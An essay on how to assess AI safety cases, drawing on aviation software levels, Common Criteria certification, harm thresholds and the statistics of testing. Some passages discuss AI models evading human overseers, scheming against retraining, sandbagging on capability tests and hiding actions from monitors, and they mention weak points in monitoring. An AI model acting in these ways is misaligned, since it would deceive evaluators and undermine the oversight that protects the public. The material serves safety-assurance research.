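Nobody can list the possible failures of a general-purpose model as briefly as the FAA does for a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. That system may run on complicated software, but the FAA observes that its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and the loss of the ability to predict windshear.

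A list of malfunctions would also miss much of the danger. The FAA defines a failure as something that stops a part from functioning as intended. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's network is functioning equally well whether it does so for a criminal or for the hospital.

These methods also assume a known setting. That assumption was harder to meet for self-driving cars, because a car that is safe on a dry motorway may not be safe on a snowy village street. Their makers therefore defined an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car is supposed to work, and assessed safety within it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Heidy Khlaaf, 2023) proposes doing the same for AI. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have so many applications that assessing their risk without such a domain is intractable, so assessors should examine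 each intended use separately. She points out that the car industry also has no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle for every domain.

Her proposal suits a hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes. It helps less with misuse, because criminals don't keep to the intended uses. For misuse, the domain would have to describe who can access the model, with what tools and under what supervision, rather than its intended uses.

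The last assumption is that engineers can trace a failure to its effect. Aircraft makers can do this with simulators, test flights and records of past failures, but the effect of a cyberattack depends on which target the attacker picks and how quickly the defenders respond. The FAA's method mostly avoids this problem because the outside events it covers don't include sabotage. The car industry's extra factors are also hard to apply to attacks. Exposure makes sense for faults that occur at random, but an attacker can wait for the worst moment.

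Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) applied the car industry's factors to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which reviewed a safety case for using the model inside the company. They rated severity high because the case was about severe harm. Exposure could also be high, depending on whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They called controllability uncertain because the model might get around its human overseers. Their conclusion that the problem called for rigorous safety engineering seems right, but two of the three ratings depended on facts that Google hadn't published.

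Aviation has a way to handle hazards whose probability can't be usefully estimated. Evacuations differ so much that the FAA can't work out the probability of failures in equipment such as emergency lighting, so it exempts this equipment from the usual limits and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. A rule for AI could likewise keep severity classes without a limit of one in a billion, but it would still need to define where each class begins.

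### Where the lines are now

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures, according to Barrett and colleagues, and so does Anthropic's 2026 draft bill. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm". Anthropic's first scaling policy, which Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, also set a much higher threshold.

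| Source and term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| UK National Protective Security Authority, "severe" | 101 to 1,000 killed, or thousands of casualties | Billions of pounds |
| Barrett and colleagues, "severe harm" | More than 100 killed, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
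| Anthropic's first policy, "catastrophic" | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind, "severe harm" | No figure | No figure |

The difference matters most for cyberattacks, because their harm is mostly financial. An attack that did $10 billion in damage would be at ten times California's threshold but far below OpenAI's.

The definitions also limit how the harm can come about. SB 53 counts a cyberattack by a model only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs the model's every step might cause $10 billion in damage without meeting that part of the definition. Anthropic's first policy covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it. A developer could argue that an attack didn't count if the attackers could have hired skilled hackers instead. Kasirzadeh objects that requiring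 direct causation leaves out harms to which AI contributes through a longer chain of events, such as an international arms race.

In a 2025 paper on AI safety, quoted by Barrett and colleagues, Google DeepMind described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and deliberately left society to decide which incidents qualify. It gave existential catastrophe as a clear case and excluded the crash of a self-driving car, on the grounds that any harm that happens regularly isn't severe. Google DeepMind presumably meant to exclude harms that society already tolerates, but taken literally, this criterion would also exclude billion-dollar cyberattacks if they happened regularly.

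A safety case that claims a model can't cause severe harm must define severe harm, or nobody can check the claim. Barrett and colleagues had to make up their own definition. DeepMind is right that a company shouldn't decide for everyone how much harm is too much, but it could have avoided choosing one definition by showing how well its argument held at several thresholds, say 50, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths.

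Experts meeting at Oxford instead sorted AI systems by expected harm, which combines a harm's severity with its likelihood. In an illustration from *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 percent chance unacceptable. For harms that nobody can estimate well, such as loss of control, the paper proposes using scenarios. The full scenario would define the top tier, and partial versions would define the lower ones.

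They think cybersecurity is a good place to use numbers because there is already a long record of attacks to compare with, existing reporting systems will pick up many new ones, and AI will probably cause small losses before large ones. But even with good numbers, it is still unclear which one should determine the severity class.

### One model in three classes

Suppose an AI model is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, and that losses are classed as minor below $10 million, serious from $10 million to $1 billion, and catastrophic above that. In the year after release, criminals use the model for 1,000 extra attacks on small businesses, each costing $100,000. There is also a 1 percent chance that somebody uses it to corrupt an update to widely used software and does $10 billion of damage.

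The expected harm for the year is

1,000 × $100,000 + 0.01 × $10 billion = $200 million

| Basis for the class | Figure | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Typical harm | $100,000 per attack | Minor |
| Expected harm | $200 million per year | Serious |
| Worst credible harm | $10 billion | Catastrophic |

These figures are invented, but one bad update could realistically cause billions of dollars in losses. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone.

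Typical harm is the easiest of the three to dismiss. The model looks minor by this measure because small attacks are common, and it would look just as minor if the rare attack cost $10 trillion.

Expected harm is useful for comparing models or deciding where to spend money on safeguards, but using it to set the standard of proof is circular, because a low estimate of the risk reduces the confidence required in that same estimate. Suppose the rule requires 95 percent confidence for serious harms and 99.9 percent for catastrophic ones. The developer estimates a 1 percent chance of the $10 billion attack, which puts the model in the serious class, so the developer has to be only 95 percent sure that the estimate is right. If the true chance were above 10 percent, the expected harm would exceed $1 billion and the model would belong in the catastrophic class.

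Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that limits on estimated risk may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Sorting by expected harm strengthens that incentive, because a low estimate would also reduce the evidence needed to support it. The severity class also depends on the period over which harm is counted. The same model's expected harm over six years is $1.2 billion, which is catastrophic, so a developer that wanted the lower class would count only one year.

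The formula L/(L + B) avoids circularity because L is only the size of the loss. Replacing L with expected harm would count the probability of harm twice.

The remaining option is to classify by worst credible harm, roughly as aviation does. A model in the catastrophic class may still be safe enough to release. Airliners have many possible failures in that class, and they fly because their makers have shown that those failures are extremely improbable.

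This method's weak point is the word "credible". Someone can always imagine a cyberattack that sets off a nuclear war and kills everyone. If any imaginable chain of events counts as credible, every capable model goes into the extinction-level class, and the classes no longer distinguish between them. One remedy is to require a written account of how the harm would happen, with a precedent or test result for each step. For example, the CrowdStrike outage is a precedent for the damage one bad update can do, and evaluators can test whether the model could break into a copy of such an update system.

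Loss of control has never happened on a catastrophic scale, so requiring a precedent for every step leading to it would be too strict. The FAA's treatment of single failures suggests a fairer rule. The FAA will disregard a possible catastrophic failure on physical grounds only if the physics is so implausible that the agency agrees the failure will never happen. For AI, once independent experts had described a plausible route to a catastrophe, the harm would stay in its severity class until the developer showed which step can't happen.

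Some facts about the setting could still lower the class, as exposure does for cars. Suppose only 20 employees can use the model, on a network with no outside connection. An auditor can confirm that without accepting the developer's estimate of how often people will misuse the model. If the model can't reach the systems it would have to attack to cause a $10 billion loss, a loss of that size may no longer be credible.

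### Who assigns the class, and how to get a lower one

Aircraft makers classify failures in their own designs, but the FAA wants them to consult it early and makes the final decision on whether a design complies. AI companies have mostly set the class boundaries themselves and decided where their own models fall. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable. Caputo and colleagues leave that choice to governments and public deliberation, but think companies are well suited to managing the risks because they have the expertise and know their systems best.

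It would make sense for legislators to set the boundaries between classes, developers to propose a class for each hazard, and an outside body to approve it before the main safety tests begin. The class should be fixed early for the same reason that the standard of proof had to be in *Santosky*. It would still need to change if the facts changed. Caputo and colleagues would reassess systems from before training until after release, for instance when someone discovers a new way around a model's safeguards.

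Even with this division, a developer could try to get its model into a lower class. Kasirzadeh observes that companies give no rigorous justification for their thresholds, and that someone who wanted to escape strict rules could argue for raising the number of deaths that sets the boundary. A developer might also consider too few threats and so put a dangerous model in too low a class. She suggests tying financial obligations to the accuracy of the classification, which would make such mistakes expensive, although a fine would be of little use after a mistake that caused human extinction.

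Splitting a hazard into pieces is harder to spot. In the example above, each small attack is minor, but 20,000 of them would cost $2 billion without any single incident coming near the boundary in SB 53. Kasirzadeh describes a similar problem, in which several models are each below the threshold but exceed it when people use them together. Aircraft makers have to look for such combined effects. The FAA warns that failures that are individually minor or major can together be hazardous or catastrophic.

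A developer could also count its safeguards before assigning the class. Caputo and colleagues allow safeguards to move a system into a lower tier, which is fine if someone has already shown that the safeguards work. Otherwise, a developer could claim that its filters stop every serious attack, drop to a lower class and then need less evidence that the filters work. The FAA lets manufacturers consider the crew's response when they classify a failure, but requires them to verify that the crew will notice the warning and can be expected to act in time. For AI, it would be safer to assign the class as if the safeguards had failed, and count them later as part of the evidence that the harm is unlikely.

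Finally, a developer could produce an estimate that falls just below the boundary. Caputo and colleagues would add a safety buffer, wider at the higher tiers and where measurements are less reliable. If the boundary for catastrophic harm is $1 billion and estimates of damage can be wrong by a factor of five, any estimate above $200 million should count as catastrophic. Developers might then aim for $190 million, but damage five times as high would still be below $1 billion.

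## Turning a severity class into required evidence

A developer can know that a failure would be catastrophic without knowing what evidence to collect. For aircraft software, the standard DO-178C lists the tasks that developers must complete for each severity class. Computer security has a similar scheme, the Common Criteria, with seven levels of scrutiny. Aircraft makers routinely work at their highest level, but for years hardly any security companies worked near the top of theirs. The main reason is that an aircraft's hazards determine its software level, whereas security companies could usually choose their own.

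### Levels for aircraft software

Testing alone can't show that software meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, because running it for a billion hours on one machine would take about 114,000 years. Regulators therefore also look at how carefully the manufacturer built and checked the software. Each severity class has a software level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no safety effect. Each level has a list of objectives, which might include showing that the code matches the design. Under European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D*, a manufacturer should satisfy every objective for its software's level.

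The manufacturer must meet some objectives "with independence". Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that someone other than the author of the code or document must do the check. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to avionics companies, gives these totals:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
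| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

For the most dangerous software, the standard mostly changes who does the checking. Between level C and level A, the number of objectives rises by only nine, but the number that must be met with independence rises from 8 to 33. Other published counts of these independent objectives are three lower at each level, which makes the increase proportionally steeper.

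Level A adds two objectives to level B. One is a stricter kind of test coverage. Suppose the software should deploy the thrust reversers only if the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them, but a programmer has written "or" instead of "and". At level B, the tests must make the whole condition true at least once and false at least once. A test with both parts true and another with both false would do that, and the faulty code would pass. At level A, the tests must show that each part can change the result by itself. One test therefore has the wheels turning with no weight on them, and the faulty code wrongly deploys the reversers. The other objective is to check any machine code that engineers can't trace back to the source code, such as instructions added by the compiler.

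### Whether more process means fewer failures

The limit for catastrophic failures is 10,000 times stricter than the limit for major ones. DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to software at any level, and nobody thinks that nine more objectives and 25 more independent checks make software 10,000 times more reliable. Engineers disagree about how much the extra work helps.

Supporters of DO-178C can point out that coding errors have rarely caused fatal airliner crashes. Sceptics reply that nobody has built the same flight software to both level A and level C and compared the failures. Level A projects also tend to have more money and more experienced engineers. Their good record doesn't show which of the 71 objectives contributed to it.

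The process also can't make up for a mistake in the requirements or in the severity class. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS did what its requirements specified. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed pilots would respond quickly.

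Many of the objectives in DO-178C would have nothing to apply to in a general-purpose AI model. Engineers can trace each line of flight software to a requirement, but developers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The Common Criteria grew out of the US Defense Department's "Orange Book" standards, which governments combined with European and Canadian ones in the 1990s. Government buyers use it for products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The vendor writes a security target, a document stating what the product is supposed to protect and under what conditions. In the process described in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the vendor sends the security target and supporting evidence to a testing laboratory, which checks the evidence against the target, runs its own tests and looks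 for vulnerabilities. A national body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

Traditionally the vendor also picked an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. The official text (Common Criteria Portal, 2022) defines the levels roughly as follows, with each including the evidence and checks of those below it.

| Level | What the evaluator receives | What the evaluator does | Attacker the product must resist |
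|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product, its user guides and a basic description of its functions | Tests it and searches public sources for possible flaws | Not stated |
| EAL2 | A basic design and the developer's test results | Repeats some of the developer's tests and analyses the design for vulnerabilities | Basic |
| EAL3 | A fuller design and evidence of controls on the development site | Checks that the developer's tests cover the security functions more completely | Basic |
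| EAL4 | A detailed design and the source code or hardware design of the security functions | Examines part of the code and uses it to look for vulnerabilities | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | A semi-formal design and well-structured code | Searches methodically for vulnerabilities | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of some security policies and a simple, layered design | Searches more thoroughly | High |
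| EAL7 | A formal description of the high-level design | Repeats all of the developer's tests | High |

A formal description uses mathematical logic, so people can prove things about it. A semi-formal one uses a restricted notation with fixed meanings, such as a diagram of the states a device can be in.

An EAL7 product has to resist the same attacker as an EAL6 product, but the evaluator has to be surer that it does. A graded bar for AI can work in much the same way.

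### Why a higher level doesn't mean more security

The level measures how closely the evaluators examined the vendor's claims, not how ambitious those claims were. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* list includes three data diodes (devices that let data through in only one direction) from 2021. One is certified at EAL1, one at EAL4+ and one at EAL7+, where the plus means that the vendor added requirements from outside the level. The EAL1 device may be free of leaks, but its evaluators had much less evidence of that than the evaluators of the other two.

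Windows is the standard example of a high assurance level attached to a modest claim. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) summarises Jonathan Shapiro's study of a version of Windows certified at EAL4. The evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile. A computer connected to the internet is constantly exposed to hostile strangers, so the certificate gave its owner little reason for confidence, even if the evaluators had done everything EAL4 required.

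Patel (2026), in *SoK*, draws on his work at an accredited American laboratory to describe other ways a vendor can make a claim easier to meet. The vendor can draw the boundary of the evaluation so narrowly that it leaves out the features customers use most. The vendor can also state that some other system will handle logins, which turns a function the laboratory would have tested into an assumption. An AI developer could likewise claim that a model is safe provided every user is honest and human monitors catch every mistake. Closer scrutiny of that claim wouldn't help much unless the evaluators also tested those two conditions.

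Even products with high levels have had serious flaws. Janovsky and colleagues mention several that let attackers recover private encryption keys. Patel describes a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal wire.

### Whether the evaluations were worth having

Even EAL1 includes independent tests of the product. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a computer security training organisation, was therefore exaggerating when he said in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007): "You are not testing the product at all. You are testing the paperwork." Shapiro objected more precisely in the same article that, even at the higher levels, evaluators had to check that the code matched its specification but did not have to review it for bugs. Buyers could therefore trust the specification without much reason to trust the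 code.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, reported some benefits of evaluation in *Information Assurance* (2006). Officials at the American scheme told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly all products and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said evaluations had improved how they developed software. But a vendor could remove a faulty feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

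GAO couldn't establish how effective the scheme was because officials hadn't collected the data. Laboratories had records of flaws and fixes but had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. Shostack, in *Common Criteria*, ridiculed the idea of spending $100,000 for a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw. That 30 percent conflicts with "nearly all" unless the two figures count different things.

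Janovsky and colleagues later collected more than 5,000 current and archived certificates and matched the certified products to a public vulnerability database. They found that some security requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is better evidence than anecdotes from vendors, but it is only a correlation. Products that meet a strict requirement may have fewer known vulnerabilities because they are simpler or because researchers spend less time attacking them.

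### Why vendors avoided the top levels

The 2007 column below comes from Route Fifty's article and covers products that the American scheme had validated. The other column comes from Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products List* and shows active certificates worldwide in mid-2025. Each row includes the "plus" versions of the level.

| Level | United States, 2007 | Worldwide, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
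| EAL1 | 5 | 20 |
| EAL2 | 90 | 255 |
| EAL3 | 33 | 102 |
| EAL4 | 53 | 373 |
| EAL5 | 3 | 353 |
| EAL6 | 0 | 171 |
| EAL7 | 2 | 5 |
| No EAL | 0 | 507 |
| Total | 186 | 1,786 |

In 2007, only five of the 186 American products were above EAL4. Cost was one reason. In the sample GAO collected from laboratories, no EAL2 to EAL4 evaluation cost more than $350,000 or took longer than 25 months. Shostack quotes other, higher laboratory figures, with EAL2 at $100,000 to $170,000 and four to six months, and EAL4 at $300,000 to $750,000 and one to two years. Vendors also needed about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing.

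Above EAL4, the vendor usually had to design the product for evaluation from the beginning. The official text describes EAL4 as the highest level a vendor can probably afford for an existing product line. EAL6 and EAL7 also require formal models, and according to the text, EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function, which rules out general-purpose operating systems.

A vendor that did pay for a long evaluation might end up with a certificate for an old product, because each certificate covers one version in one configuration. GAO surveyed 18 federal agencies that had bought evaluated products, and ten said the products on the official list weren't the latest versions. Agency security staff might have to choose between a certified product that needed an update and an updated one without a certificate. Vendors could ask for a review of only the changes, which helped,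 but Audrey Dale, who ran the American scheme, still called the delay "a huge problem" in 2007.

A high level didn't give access to many foreign markets either. In 2006, 22 countries recognised each other's certificates, but only up to EAL4. In the United States, the National Security Agency had to test anything above that itself. The member countries lowered the general limit to EAL2 in 2014.

Most importantly, few buyers asked for higher levels. From July 2002, US policy required evaluated products for national security systems, but GAO's account of it mentions no minimum level. If EAL2 was enough to sell to an agency, a vendor had little reason to pay for EAL6. Wesley Higaki, who ran product certification at the security company Symantec, told Route Fifty, "We're just going through the motions."

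*System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, gives a more general explanation: one party often pays for protection while another bears the risk of failure. The problem is worse in frontier AI because the developer pays for the evidence while the public bears most of the risk of a catastrophe.

### Products that did reach the top

By 2025 the higher levels were no longer rare, with about 30 percent of active certificates at EAL5 or above. But all 171 certificates at EAL6 came from France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain, and most were probably for chips. Smart cards and related chips accounted for 712 active certificates, more than any other category. Janovsky and colleagues note that the results of an earlier study of products at EAL4+ apply only to chips and smart cards.

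Smart cards are an exception for good reasons. A chip in a bank card does a few things, and its maker can sell millions of copies without changing the design. A thief can attack a stolen card at home for weeks. The banks and governments that buy the chips lose money or credibility if the security fails, so they have reason to demand strong evidence. European governments also agreed among themselves to recognise higher levels for smart cards, which made a high level more valuable to a vendor.

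Data diodes and separation kernels are also small products with narrow functions. A separation kernel is the core of an operating system, built to keep programs from affecting one another except through approved channels. Green Hills Software's separation kernel, INTEGRITY-178B, reached EAL6+ in 2008. Unlike these products, frontier models are huge and perform a wide range of tasks, and their makers replace them every few months.

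### What the United States and Europe did next

In 2006 NIAP, the American scheme, planned to concentrate on medium and high assurance with much less funding. It later abandoned the levels and now relies on protection profiles, which are standard sets of requirements for types of product such as firewalls. Patel explains that each product must match the profile for its type, "no more and no less". In 2025, none of the 181 active American certificates had an EAL.

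The American approach solves the Windows problem fairly well, because a vendor can no longer choose a convenient set of claims. Buyers can also compare two products that have passed the same tests. But the required evidence no longer depends on what is at stake, so a firewall needs the same evidence whether it protects a ministry's routine documents or its war plans. The approach also works poorly for unusual products. Patel gives the example of a profile written for a self-contained appliance when the vendor's product is a program that depends on its host computer.

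The European Union kept a graded scheme, EUCC, which is its version of the Common Criteria. EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how thorough the vulnerability analysis is and how capable an attacker it assumes. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published guidelines on handling minor and major changes to certified products, and it lists protection profiles certified at the two highest levels of vulnerability analysis. In sec-certs' *Common Criteria* database, a chip platform from the Dutch company NXP has an EUCC certificate from May 2026 at EAL5 that lasts five years, while American certificates from the same month last two years and mostly have no level.

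EU law requires the level to match the risk of the product's intended use, taking into account the probability and impact of an incident. A vendor that underestimated the probability could therefore justify weaker evidence. Expected harm is a poor basis for AI severity classes because of the same circularity.

An AI rule could combine the two approaches. Something like a protection profile would set what every developer has to show for a given hazard, such as that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. An assurance level would set how much evidence and independent checking the severity class requires, so developers wouldn't choose either what they have to show or how thoroughly they have to show it.

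### What to expect from levels for AI

People have begun to propose comparable levels for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has drafted guidance that sorts machine-learning systems by how much authority they have, from assisting a pilot to acting on their own. A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC groups AI techniques by whether engineers can apply existing safety standards to them. Engineers can do so for some techniques and can fill the gaps with additional methods for others. For the rest, nobody can yet specify methods that would be good enough, and today's large language models probably belong in this last group. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, mainly require stronger safeguards, rather than stronger proof, as models become more capable.

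The Common Criteria has a longer record than any of these schemes, and that record gives some idea of what could go wrong. If developers can choose their own assurance level, most will probably choose the lowest one that lets them release the model. The law would have to tie the level to the severity class, as DO-178C does, and stop developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator. Shapiro said that some Common Criteria vendors negotiated with one laboratory and went "down the street" to another if they didn't get what they wanted.

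If the top level required a formal proof that a frontier model will never cause a catastrophe, no model would reach it soon. Evidence of that quality is more realistic for the equipment around the model. Suppose a data diode carries an AI agent's logs to a separate computer. Even if the agent took over its own machine, it couldn't use the diode to alter the logs already stored. At least one data diode has reached EAL7, so the evidence for this part of a safety case could be very strong. It still wouldn't show that the logs were complete, or that anyone would read them in time.

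AI certificates would also go out of date quickly. If an evaluation took one or two years, as EAL4 evaluations did by some accounts, many models would be outdated before it finished. Reviewing only the changes is reasonable for a firewall if a patch affects one part of it, but a little more training can alter a model's behaviour in places that nobody thought to check. A rule would need a list of the changes that cancel a certificate and tests that evaluators can repeat in days. Patel counts frequent updates and AI components among the problems that remain unsolved in the Common Criteria.

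He also describes a difficulty with evidence that is likely to be worse for AI. A successful login is easy to record. But if an evaluator types the wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows only that the connection closed, not that the product rejected the password for the right reason. Similarly, a model that fails a test on making a pathogen might be unable to do it, or might be performing below its ability. Recording 1,000 failures instead of ten doesn't show which. A higher assurance level would have to require a different kind of evidence, such as test results after specialists have retrained the model to perform as well as it can.

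The body that runs such a scheme should record what each evaluation finds and which models later cause incidents, and should write this into its contracts with laboratories from the start. The American scheme hadn't done so by 2006, several years after it began, so GAO couldn't tell whether the scheme's evaluations made products more secure. With those records, a regulator could eventually check whether models at higher assurance levels cause fewer incidents, though not whether they cause fewer catastrophes, which should be too rare to count.

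## Measuring how sure a safety case makes us

If catastrophes are too rare to count, a developer can't use its record to show how sure it should be. It can instead try to add up the doubts in its safety case, or run a great many tests. Both methods work for modest claims, but neither comes close to supporting a figure like one in ten million.

### How small doubts add up

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to quantify confidence in an inability argument about cyberattacks. They filled in a published template with invented details. The main claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it: that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

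Nobody can test a model on a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet, so the second claim depends on reacting quickly. The developer claims that it would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that the attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time. The seven-day claim depends on three steps:

- Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days.
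- The developer takes the model offline within one more day.

Each step needs evidence and an assumption that the evidence is relevant. For example, a successful shutdown drill supports the third step only if the drill resembles a real emergency. The three steps therefore contribute six parts, and the seventh is the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay.

The claim holds only if all seven parts do. If they are independent and each has probability p, the chance that all of them hold is p⁷. For 95 percent confidence in the claim,

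p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

so the developer must be about 99.3 percent sure of every part. Adding up the doubts gives almost the same answer, because 5 percent of doubt shared among seven parts is about 0.7 percent each. Barrett and colleagues say that this method also assumes independence, but it doesn't need to. Overlapping doubts can only make the total smaller, so the sum gives a minimum level of confidence either way.

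The same arithmetic shows what happens with a longer argument or a stricter standard.

| Confidence wanted in the claim | Number of parts | Confidence needed in each part |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7 | 99.3% |
| 95% | 70 | 99.93% |
| 99.9% | 7 | 99.986% |
| 99.9% | 70 | 99.9986% |

Barrett and colleagues expect that even 99.3 percent confidence would be extremely hard to reach for any of these parts. For example, it would mean being that sure that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. When they used more modest illustrative figures of 60, 90 and 80 percent for the three steps, and allowed for some further doubt about the assumptions, the resulting confidence in the seven-day claim was only 20 percent.

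Multiplying also gives more thorough arguments lower scores, because every extra claim that carries any doubt reduces the result. A developer could therefore raise its score by leaving out a worry. The method's inventors suggest adjusting the figures upwards by hand for a more careful argument, but then the result depends on who adjusts them.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

The method, Assurance 2.0, comes from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Before anyone calculates a probability, reviewers search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the case. A defeater can contradict a claim, discredit the evidence for it, or break the link between the two. In the cyber example, the developer has rehearsed the emergency shutdown successfully, but there is evidence that staff wouldn't follow the protocol under pressure. Until someone resolves that doubt, the shutdown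 claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it.

Developers are badly placed to find defeaters in their own cases, because they are trying to show that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues therefore want outsiders whose job is to break the argument. They mention that an outside review of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch.

They also tried to estimate how likely each doubt was to be justified. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the roles of different experts and let them revise their answers over up to five rounds. The panel put the chance that developers would have incentives not to shut a model down at 67 percent, and the chance that a model would scheme to get around further training at 19 percent. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, but copies of one model share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence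 that they are right. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus across 100 general forecasting questions. That is encouraging, but few questions about AI safety cases ever get a definite answer to check against.

### Whether a second argument helps

The seven parts form a chain, so the argument fails if any of them does. Adding a separate argument for the same claim has the opposite effect, because both arguments would have to fail. If each is 90 percent likely to be right and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is

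0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Two fairly weak arguments, each leaving 10 percent doubt, would together support a claim with 99 percent confidence if they failed independently. But if the second argument fails half the time when the first one does, the doubt is 5 percent rather than 1 percent.

Software engineers have tried to use independence in the same way. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each output. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in any hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 percent. Experiments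 can't settle which figure is right, because engineers would have to measure joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they hope to rule out.

Experiments have shown that separately written versions of a program are more reliable together than alone, but by much less than if they failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, attribute this partly to some inputs being difficult for everybody. If one version gets an input wrong, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to get it wrong too.

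An AI developer might argue both that a model did poorly on tests of hacking ability and that monitors never caught it trying to hack anything. Both arguments could fail for the same reason, because a model that could hide its ability from the testers might also be able to hide its actions from the monitors. A capability test and a network with no outside connection would make a better pair, because a mistake in scoring the test wouldn't affect the network's isolation.

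### How much clean tests can show

Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of trials. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can claim a failure rate below about 1 percent, and after 3,000, below about 0.1 percent. To claim a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million trials without a failure.

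Software could complete three million trials. At a minute per trial, 1,000 copies of a model would finish in about 50 hours, though someone would still have to judge all the answers. Trials with human beginners couldn't get near that number; Hong and colleagues had 153 people. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high. If people had a billion conversations with a model in a year, that rate per conversation would mean 1,000 dangerous ones.

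Testing can't show that flight software meets aviation's limit on failures, even with many copies running at once. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a longer version of their earlier paper. With 10,000 copies running, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

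Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a sensible observer should believe. If the observer starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours without failing, so even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a billion hours of failure-free observation. A 1,000-hour test can make people confident of a million failure-free hours only if they already more or less believed the program was that reliable.

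A good record with earlier products adds less confidence in a new one than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company's first ten models were all safe, the probability that the next is safe would be 11/12, or about 92 percent. Even this figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

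Fixing problems as they appear doesn't solve this either. In data from one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Developers fix the frequent faults early, and the rare ones remain. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so developers need more trials without failures after each fix. The same is true of an AI model after further training.

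Very reliable software is possible. American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew how reliable the switches were because they had run very many of them for years. A regulator deciding whether to allow a model's first release has no such record.

### When a model recognises the test

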